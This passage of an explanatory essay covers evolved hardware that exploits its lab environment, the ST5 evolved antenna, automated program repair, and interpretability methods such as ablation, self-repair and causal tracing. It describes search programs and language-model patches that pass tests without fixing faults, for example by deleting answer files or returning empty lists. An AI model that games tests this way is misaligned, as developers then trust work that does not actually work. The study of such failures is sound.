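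Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

They had little success explaining how the circuits work. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the real circuit failed to oscillate. The switches almost certainly matter, but an engineer can probe only their connections, not their internal circuitry. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones, about the most routine repair in electronics, could ruin the circuit because it changed the frequency by as much as 30%, or 7.5 kHz on a 25 kHz output.

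### The evolved radio

Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes, showed that they were not stable oscillators. Their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

The fitness function allowed this in two ways. The amplitude term rewarded circuits for amplifying any signal, and the frequency term covered only 2 milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency. Some of the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. A longer sample would probably have exposed the fluctuation, but it would also have slowed every test. Removing the amplitude term would have brought back the original difficulty of starting the search.

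The circuits had no aerial to pick up radio waves, so they used the copper tracks printed on the board instead. One end of the tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even the tiny voltages that radio waves induce in the copper could affect the circuit. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage also rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close. It fell again if that person touched an electrical earth.

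An engineer who read the circuit diagram would have taken the open switch for a disconnection and the tracks for plain wiring.

### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the order of the switches

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was attached. They were using the oscilloscope, which has a resistance of 10 million ohms, as a path to 0 volts. He checked this in a simulation, where the circuit worked once he added a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. This complete diagnosis suggests a simple repair, which is to solder in a real resistor.

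Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even with good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. Bird and Layzell attributed this to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage.

When Layzell loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it worked with the soldering iron on or off, so it did not need the iron. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original one. The circuit seems to have needed some starting condition, perhaps a leftover charge, that only the original order produced. Disconnecting the iron had presumably knocked the circuit out of the state that this starting condition put it in.

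Two copies of this circuit could therefore behave differently even with every switch in the same position. If one worked and the other failed, comparing their settings one by one would not reveal the fault.

### How a constant condition becomes a component

A circuit's score depends on its design, x, and its surroundings, e, which include the room, the power supply, the instruments and the particular transistors on the board. The search changes x while e stays close to some value e₀. If two designs score the same at e₀, selection does not favor the one that would also work under other conditions. Anything that stays constant throughout the search can therefore end up acting as a component, even though it won't appear in a diagram of the circuit.

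This circuit interacted with its surroundings. Unplugging a soldering iron stopped it, though doing so has no effect on most circuits. Ablation inside the circuit will not find such a dependence, because the part it depends on is outside. The repairer must also change the surroundings, and must think of which parts of them to change.

Other groups found similar dependences. The oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, were sensitive to temperature and to which chip they ran on. Their success also depended on how their frequency was measured. When an instrument samples a signal too rarely, a fast oscillation can look like a slow one, and the Bell Labs circuits ran at a multiple of the target frequency that looked like the target. Layzell avoided this error by measuring frequency with a dedicated converter. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved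 in 2021 failed in the cold as well as in the heat. In a refrigerator at 7°C, it produced the correct output only after several minutes, as the chip neared its normal running temperature.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search run in simulation could never have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect the design. They regard this as a drawback, since they wanted searches that could invent new kinds of sensor. The only earlier example they knew of was a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate. Pask trained it in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. But the same limitation is useful to someone who has to keep a design working, because a design found in simulation can't depend on a soldering iron that nobody put in the model,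 although it can depend on the model's errors.

### Scoring each design on several chips

Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that live where conditions hardly vary, which tend to be specialists. General solutions appear only where conditions vary a lot. Thompson applied the same idea to hardware when he planned to score each circuit on several chips at different temperatures. By 1998 he also planned to vary the supply voltage, and he called the apparatus the Evolvatron.

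Thompson and Layzell published a follow-up to the tone experiment in 2000. According to Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, the task and circuit size were unchanged, but the researchers tested each design on four chips at once. They scored the design on each chip by the difference between its outputs for the two tones, minus a penalty if the output kept switching during a single tone. The design's fitness was the lowest of its four scores.

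Using the lowest score instead of the average can change which circuit the search keeps. Suppose one circuit scores 0.99 on three chips and 0.40 on the fourth, while another scores 0.80 on all four. A search that used the average would keep the first circuit, which averages 0.84 against 0.80, even though its lowest score is only half that of the second.

The search kept one design at a time, made three random changes to the settings of its cells, and reversed them if the new version was worse. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but nobody could say exactly how it worked. Testing under varied conditions had made the circuit more robust without making it easier to understand.

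It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra chips, because the follow-up experiment also made a clock available. Thompson's 1996 circuit had no clock, and its timing drifted with temperature. In the follow-up, the search could set each cell to use a clock, which keeps steady time whatever the chip's temperature.

Testing under varied conditions also protects a design only against the variations that someone thought to include. For example, four chips in one laboratory would all receive radio signals from the same computers.

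Other engineers preferred to find a separate design for each set of conditions. NASA's *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* (EHW means evolvable hardware) proposes evolving a new circuit whenever the temperature moves outside the old one's range, and using several circuits to cover a very wide range. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a similar plan for space missions, in which equipment facing temperatures below −220°C or above 470°C would redesign and reconfigure its circuits during operation. Whitley and colleagues mention that Takahashi and others applied a version of this idea to individual chips, using a genetic algorithm after manufacture to correct timing errors between a chip's clocks. This approach puts no limit on how specialised a design can be, but someone has to notice when conditions have changed and have time for another search.

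### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three satellites about half a metre across, built to test new technology while measuring how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each had one antenna on top and one underneath. A contractor designed a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere independently used genetic algorithms to search for a design.

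The main requirement concerned gain, which is how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. The unit here is dBic, a logarithmic scale on which 0 matches an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions, and −5 is about a third as strong. The first specification required at least 0 dBic at all angles between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis. It also limited reflected power to under 1% at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency (voltage ratios of 1.2 and 1.5). The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15 centimetres in height and diameter.

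One of the two algorithms described an antenna as a list of instructions, each of which either added a wire of a given length or turned by a given angle. The program built one arm from the list and added three copies, each rotated by a further 90°. A standard electromagnetic simulator, NEC4, then calculated the antenna's gain and reflection.

The researchers took several precautions against errors in the simulation. They set the target at 0.5 dBic to leave a margin over the required 0 dBic. They simulated each design several times with small random errors in the wire thickness and joint angles, and counted only the worst result. Antennas found this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. To save time, the simulator treated the satellite as an endless sheet of metal, so they checked the best designs again on a sheet of the right size and shape. Finally, they built the two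 best antennas and tested them in a radio test chamber.

The better-documented of the two met the gain requirement, but its description would have been awkward to edit by hand. Some of its wires followed chains of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough, and changing an early rotation also redirects the wires that come after it.

While this antenna was going through its tests for flight, the mission's launch vehicle changed, and the satellites were now bound for a much lower orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues give the new requirements and the changes to the search:

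| | First orbit | Revised orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 35,000 km | Much lower |
| Gain at 40° to 80° from the axis | At least 0 dBic | At least 0 dBic |
| Gain at 0° to 40° from the axis | No requirement | At least −5 dBic |
| Shape allowed | Four identical arms, with branches | One arm, no branches |
| Third factor in the score | Number of angles below the minimum gain | Evenness of gain around the axis |

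The first antenna's gain fell steeply at angles less than 20° from the axis. This had been acceptable because the original specification, and therefore the score, did not cover those angles, but they now mattered.

Changing the score alone could not have fixed this, because four identical arms at right angles to one another always produce zero gain straight along the axis, whatever their shape. The engineers recognised this and restricted the search to designs with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely enough.

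The engineers then rewrote the gain part of the score so that each angle had its own target and weight. The target was 2 dBic from 0° to 80°. A gain of 1 dBic added one penalty point, but the penalty rose three times as fast below 0 dBic, so a gain of −1 dBic added five. At the receiving frequency, the program gave these points a weight of 1.0 from 40° to 80° and 0.1 closer to the axis, where the requirement was looser. Because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute, the engineers also penalised gain that varied around the axis.

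NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes within one month of the change. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report that both antennas performed acceptably against the new specification. One of them became the first hardware designed by an evolutionary search to go into space, on 22 March 2006.

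Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the evolved antennas' advantage. The contractor had designed the helix for the first orbit and concentrated its transmitting gain between about 75° and 90° from the axis, as the mission's managers then preferred. NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, a page on the mission's website, says that each satellite would carry only one evolved antenna, so 80% is a better measure than 93% of how much the mission benefited.

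### Why repeating the search was cheap

A page of numbers specified everything, or nearly everything, the mission needed from the antenna, so the new design did not have to resemble the old one in any other respect. A side effect matters only if it changes something that somebody relies on, and here the engineers could list all such things and include the important ones in the score. The old antenna had also never flown, so nobody had come to depend on its unlisted properties.

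The simulator was also reliable. It let the search try large numbers of designs without building them, and chamber tests confirmed its predictions for the few the team built. Layzell had no such simulator. His oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, so he had to test every candidate on the real board, where designs could develop hidden dependences.

The second of the original algorithms described an antenna arm with four straight segments using only 12 numbers, but the search for the flight antenna still ran for days on a supercomputer. Retraining a large neural network is a search over billions of numbers, and nobody can write out everything the finished model should do.

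The search still needed people who understood antennas. The team estimated that its first antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. Much of the skill went into choosing what to search over and what to score, and the engineers had to revise both when the orbit changed.

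## Software repaired by search, 2009 to 2026

Few programs have requirements as complete as those for NASA's antennas. Programmers usually have a set of tests instead, each pairing an input with its expected output. Since 2009, researchers have searched for repairs by using tests like these to score the candidates.

In this work people wrote the faulty program, and the search produces only the repair. The main difficulty is that a search will remove a fault in any way the tests allow, and the tests seldom cover everything users need. This differs from the difficulty Thompson faced with his circuit, because ordinary programs have functions and modules that a programmer can read.

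### How GenProg makes a patch

The best-known system of this kind is GenProg, which repairs C programs with a genetic algorithm. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, using a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. The program keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until b reaches 0, and then prints a. If a is 0 at the start, it correctly prints b but then keeps subtracting 0 from b forever.

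The repair takes five steps:

1. The user supplies a test that fails and at least one that passes. Here the inputs 0 and 55 should give 55, but the program never finishes. The inputs 1071 and 1029 correctly give 21.
2. GenProg records which statements each test runs. Only the failing test reaches the statement that prints b, so most changes will be made around there.
3. It makes 40 copies of the program and mutates them by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or swapping two. It never writes a new statement.
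4. It compiles and runs every copy. A copy earns 1 point for each test that the original program passed and 10 for the test that it failed. Higher-scoring copies are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and the search continues for up to ten generations or until a copy passes every test.
5. It trims the successful copy, discarding every change that the program can lose and still pass all the tests.

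In the example, the search inserts two statements after the one that prints b. The first ends the program, so the second, which subtracts b from a, never runs. Trimming removes the second statement and leaves a correct one-line patch.

The passing test matters as much as the failing one. A program that just prints b and stops would pass the test that the original fails, but it would print 1029 instead of 21 for the other pair. Weimer and colleagues saw the same problem in a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. GenProg closed the hole by disabling POST requests altogether, unless the tests included one, in which case it closed the hole and kept the feature.

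GenProg repaired all ten programs in that first study. In 2012, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, tested an improved version on 105 defects from eight open-source projects with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. It reported repairs for 55 defects, or 52%, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time. It compared two of the repairs in detail with the developers' own and left the quality of the rest for later study.

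### Passing the tests and being correct

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked whether each published patch really gave the right output on every test and whether it fixed the defect.

| | Reported as repairs | Pass all the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's patches | 414 | 110 | 5 |
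| Defects with at least one such patch | 55 | 18 | 2 |

The drop from 414 to 110 came from faults in the testing software. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore crash the script in a way that GenProg counted as a pass.

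The drop from 110 to 5 came from gaps in the tests. Of the 110 patches, 104 (95%) had the same effect as deleting one piece of the program or making it stop early. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature and no test required it to work, so removing the feature removed the failure. One patch to libtiff deleted a faulty check on the size of a number, which brought back an old security hole that could let an attacker run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

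To see how much of GenProg's performance came from deletion, Qi and colleagues wrote a much simpler program called Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, both slightly more than GenProg.

Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For the one Python defect GenProg fixed, the developers had removed 17 lines of special date handling and a table those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left an empty table. Qi and colleagues counted its patches for this defect as correct.

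GenProg's creators also think that comparing a patch with the developers' own fix can be too strict a test. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patch to the directory server OpenLDAP that deleted a faulty loop. The deletion also stopped the server from accepting request tags numbered above 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so nobody would notice. This is a fair defence of that patch, but it depends on somebody having looked up how many tags there are. The tests alone could not have shown that the deletion was safe.

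### Faults removed to the letter

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects some more extreme cases. In one, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which they had stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores because one of them had deleted the answer files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that the scoring program gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. In a third experiment, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because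 sleeping uses none.

Researchers call the general problem overfitting, and it also arises when developers train a language model on scenarios that resemble the ones used to test it. In the sorting case, one more check, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, would have ruled out the empty list.

According to the collection, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced working programs in all these cases. Qi and colleagues had less success with the larger benchmark. They repaired the testing software, added a test to expose each incorrect patch, and repeated the searches that had produced those patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. When they added tests to expose those too, it produced no patches.

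They suggest two reasons. GenProg may have had no correct patch to find. The changes a later system could make included correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches. The score also gave the search very little guidance. For most defects, the unrepaired program failed only one test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than a useless one. An early version of Thompson's score for the tone circuit had failed for the same reason. Better tests rule out wrong repairs but don't necessarily help a search find the right one.

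### Why a third of random changes do no visible harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) found that random changes to a program often have no noticeable effect. They took 22 programs, including production software, and copied, deleted or swapped statements at random, making one change to each copy of a program. On average, 36.8% of the changed copies still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Biologists call this kind of tolerance mutational robustness, and a change that doesn't affect the tested behaviour is called neutral.

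Every mutation in Fisher's model moves the organism, so the model has no neutral changes of this kind, but programs do. Schulte and colleagues manually examined 35 neutral changes to a sorting program and found that every changed version still sorted correctly. Twelve of the changes only altered the spacing of the output, ten altered internal values without affecting the result, and six added redundant work. In a separate experiment, they accumulated 250 neutral changes in another sorting program, and it still passed its tests.

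Weak tests can make a program look more tolerant than it is, and Schulte and colleagues took this seriously. They changed only code that the tests actually run, and counted changes that compiled to identical code only once. They also compared programs with different qualities of test:

| Programs | Share of the code that the tests run | Neutral changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four small sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
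| Four programs from a software-testing collection | 82% to 96% | 29.8% |
| Fourteen production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

For one sorting program, they also tried tests that ignored the output and required only that the program compile and run without crashing. The neutral share rose to 84.8%, compared with about 27% under proper tests, so more than half of all the changes had broken the sorting without failing the weak tests. The libtiff tests that misled GenProg had much the same weakness. An estimate of 25% to 30% for real tolerance is probably more trustworthy because it comes from the best-tested programs, though most of these are small.

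### Tolerant of damage, hard to repair

Repairs are much rarer than neutral changes because a repair must change one output in a particular way and preserve the others, while a neutral change only has to preserve the tested outputs. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then made 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using any test that revealed the bugs. On average, about 19 of a program's 5,000 variants passed the test for at least one of the bugs, and in three programs none did. Each bug had only one test, so some of these repairs may be no better than GenProg's.

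The slack that lets a program tolerate damage can also make a repair ineffective. If a program calculates a value and later overwrites it, neither a random error in the first calculation nor a correction to it affects the result. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation on the same research, similarly notes that robustness in biology hinders evolution in the short run, because any one mutation is less likely to have an effect. Over longer periods it mostly helps, since a population can accumulate harmless variations that later prove useful.

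Neutral changes can also interact. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) cites later work by Schulte's group in which several changes, each neutral on its own, together made a program pass an additional test. An engineer who tried them one at a time would have discarded them all.

Most of the successful variants in the planted-bug experiment left the bug where it was. About 88% of them changed code more than five lines away, so that the bug no longer showed. A repair like this can create sign epistasis, in which a change that would have helped before the repair does harm after it. Suppose a function returns a number that is one too high, and a patch elsewhere subtracts one from the result. The program now works, but if another engineer later corrects the original mistake, the result will be one too low.

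### Patches written by language models

Language models now write patches for much larger problems than GenProg could handle, and researchers still judge most of these patches by tests. A common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from real Python projects. Each pairs a description of a problem with the tests the project's developers added when they fixed it. They wrote the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix.

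In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong patches these tests let through. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025. A language model then wrote stricter tests, first for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. Next, it wrote incorrect patches that still passed and added tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

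One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed it without converting other kinds of value, such as numbers, into text. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

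The 20% figure depends on the new tests being fair. Yu and colleagues checked by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests requiring details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before counting. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. Earlier checks found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the test-passing patches were incorrect. The extra tests from *UTBoost* (2025) rejected only about 1% of the patches that Yu and colleagues collected. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since each method counts only the errors it catches.

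Faults in the testing software also recurred. *UTBoost* found that SWE-bench's program for reading test output had missed many results and wrongly passed 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

Even so, these patches are far better than GenProg's. About 95% of the GenProg patches that passed the tests were wrong. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because Qi and colleagues judged each patch individually, while a patch that passes stricter tests may still be wrong. But it fits their 2015 argument that repair systems needed information beyond the tests. Their example was Prophet, which learned from past human fixes what good patches look like and correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects. Language models have learned from far more code, and they also get a written description of the problem.

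Stricter tests can also reject good repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests seemed to require something that a reasonable fix could lack. The researchers loosened only that requirement and regraded patches that had failed, and between 64% and 72% of them passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since they passed an easier test, but a search scored on the original tests would have discarded all of them, including any correct ones.

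## Finding the faulty part of a trained network, 2017 to 2026

Nobody can find a fault in a trained network by reading its weights the way a programmer reads code, so someone who wants to make a targeted repair usually begins by disabling a part, seeing what goes wrong and inferring what the part does. Thompson clamped the cells of his tone circuit for the same reason. This inference is less reliable than it seems, even on a chip whose workings engineers fully understand.

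### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost the same form, the Atari games console. Others had already photographed the chip and worked out every connection, so a simulation could reproduce each transistor as the chip ran real games. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the simulated chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

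Disabling any one of 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. For some of these, only Donkey Kong stopped, which might suggest that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits. A transistor will seem specific to Donkey Kong if the other two games don't need it while starting up, but a fourth game might. The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong depends on the transistor, but it tested only three games, so it couldn't rule out that other programs depend on it too. An engineer who removed the transistor to get rid of Donkey Kong could also break those programs.

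The researchers thought the experiment would have revealed more if the chip had performed a single function, such as the same arithmetic operation at every step. They added that getting a brain to do only one thing is extremely difficult. The same is true of a language model, which needs grammar, vocabulary and often facts to complete even a short sentence.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own numbers to the lists, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

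Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher score makes a token more probable.

Because the layers add their outputs together, a researcher can calculate how much any one component's output raises or lowers the score of a given answer. This direct effect excludes whatever later components do with that output.

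### Ablation and causal tracing

Ablation measures the total effect, including what happens later. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used a version with four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and record the score of its top answer, "baseball".
2. Give it a different prompt and save the output of the component under test.
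3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the component's output with the saved one. Let all the later components respond to the change.
4. Compare the new score for "baseball" with the old one.

A single replacement gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts.

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, damages the input first and then looks for values that restore the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

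1. Run the prompt normally. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, put back the values from the normal run.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" rises, then repeat the process for every token and group of layers.

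If restoring one set of values raised the probability to 0.5, it would recover 0.499 of the 0.922 lost, or about 54%. The results map where the model carries information about the Space Needle as it computes the answer. Researchers have used such maps to decide which weights to edit.

### One neuron, several concepts

A repairer who has found a part that contributes to a fault also needs to know what else that part does. Many neurons seem to do several unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Silencing it to correct a mistake about cars could make the network worse at recognizing cats.

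The usual explanation has been superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each one by a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy experiment with 400 features and 30 neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they represent three concepts, A, B and C, by these activations:

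| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the current activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the network sets negative readings to zero, it can represent any one of the three concepts perfectly. When A and B are both present, their readings drop to 0.5 each, so the arrangement works well only if the concepts seldom occur together.

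A repairer who wants to remove B might silence neuron 2. This leaves A intact, but B and C then both produce activations of −0.5 and 0, so they become indistinguishable. Silencing neuron 1 instead would remove A. Subtracting B's combination from the activations works better. It eliminates B, but still lowers the readings for A and C from 1 to 0.75.

This is why many researchers stopped studying individual neurons and began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the combinations. Even a perfect list of combinations might not be enough. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the combinations still have to share the limited set of numbers in the residual stream. Two combinations that never occur together can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing useful, and an engineer reading the weights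 could mistake it for part of the mechanism behind a fault.

### Other parts compensate for the missing one

McGrath and colleagues measured the effects of removing components from a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than the direct effect alone. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later components that use its output.

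Later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some groups of neurons in late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

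Suppose an attention head contributes 2.0 to an answer's score, and other components add 1.4 when someone removes it. Ablation then shows a loss of only 0.6, though the head was supplying 2.0. If the backup components add nothing while the head is working, the full set of tests looks like this:

| Components removed | Change in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The head | −0.6 |
| The backups | 0 |
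| Both | −2.0 |

The backups look useless when tested alone, a mistake that Thompson's program could avoid by keeping its earlier clamps on.

The compensation can also make a repair fail. Suppose the wrong answer leads the right one by 1.0. Based on the head's direct effect alone, removing the head should put the right answer ahead by 1.0, but after compensation the wrong answer still leads by 0.4.

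Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads instead of all the heads in a layer. They tested several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

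Part of the compensation needs no backup component at all. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

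For example, an answer might have a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured.

They trace another part to small sets of neurons that partly erase the output of earlier components, and erase less when that output is missing. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so a repairer can't remove one fixed set of backups along with the head.

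Nobody knows why training produces this compensation. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. McGrath's team suggests that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss. This idea resembles Thompson's view that genetic algorithms can favour circuits that mutations tend not to disturb, but for language models it remains a conjecture.

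A similar effect appears in undamaged models, where a layer can partly cancel what the previous layer added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in size, this means the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first. On average, layers further apart showed no such pattern, and neither did neighbouring layers in the GPT-2 and Phi families.

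Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. A repair that strengthens or weakens a layer's output may therefore lose part of its effect one layer later. They think this helps explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature to an extreme degree to steer a model.

### The right place to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best place for a repair. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers. They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing finds the right target, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

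Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, chosen for ROME using tracing results averaged over many facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96% of the possible rise in the false answer's probability, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in how well edits worked. This left more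 for tracing to predict, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar when they scored each edit by its effect on related facts that should have stayed the same, so tracing was no better at finding a place with few side effects.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information accumulated at other layers. Most of the repairs that Schulte's group found in ordinary programs also left the bug in place. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the repairer has found where the model stores the fact. Tracing shows where information travels during a run, not where changing the weights will work.

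Despite these results, tracing can still help with editing. Averaged over many facts, it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models that are small by 2026 standards. A fault such as flattery or deception might behave differently.

### The case for readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts. He had helped to find the original evidence for this idea, and now thinks that he and others misread that evidence. He argues that the last layer of Inception v1 was hard to interpret because of flaws in the network's architecture, and that weak tools made those flaws look worse. When he trained an improved version of the same size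 on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. He says many neurons that seem to mix concepts grew by small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

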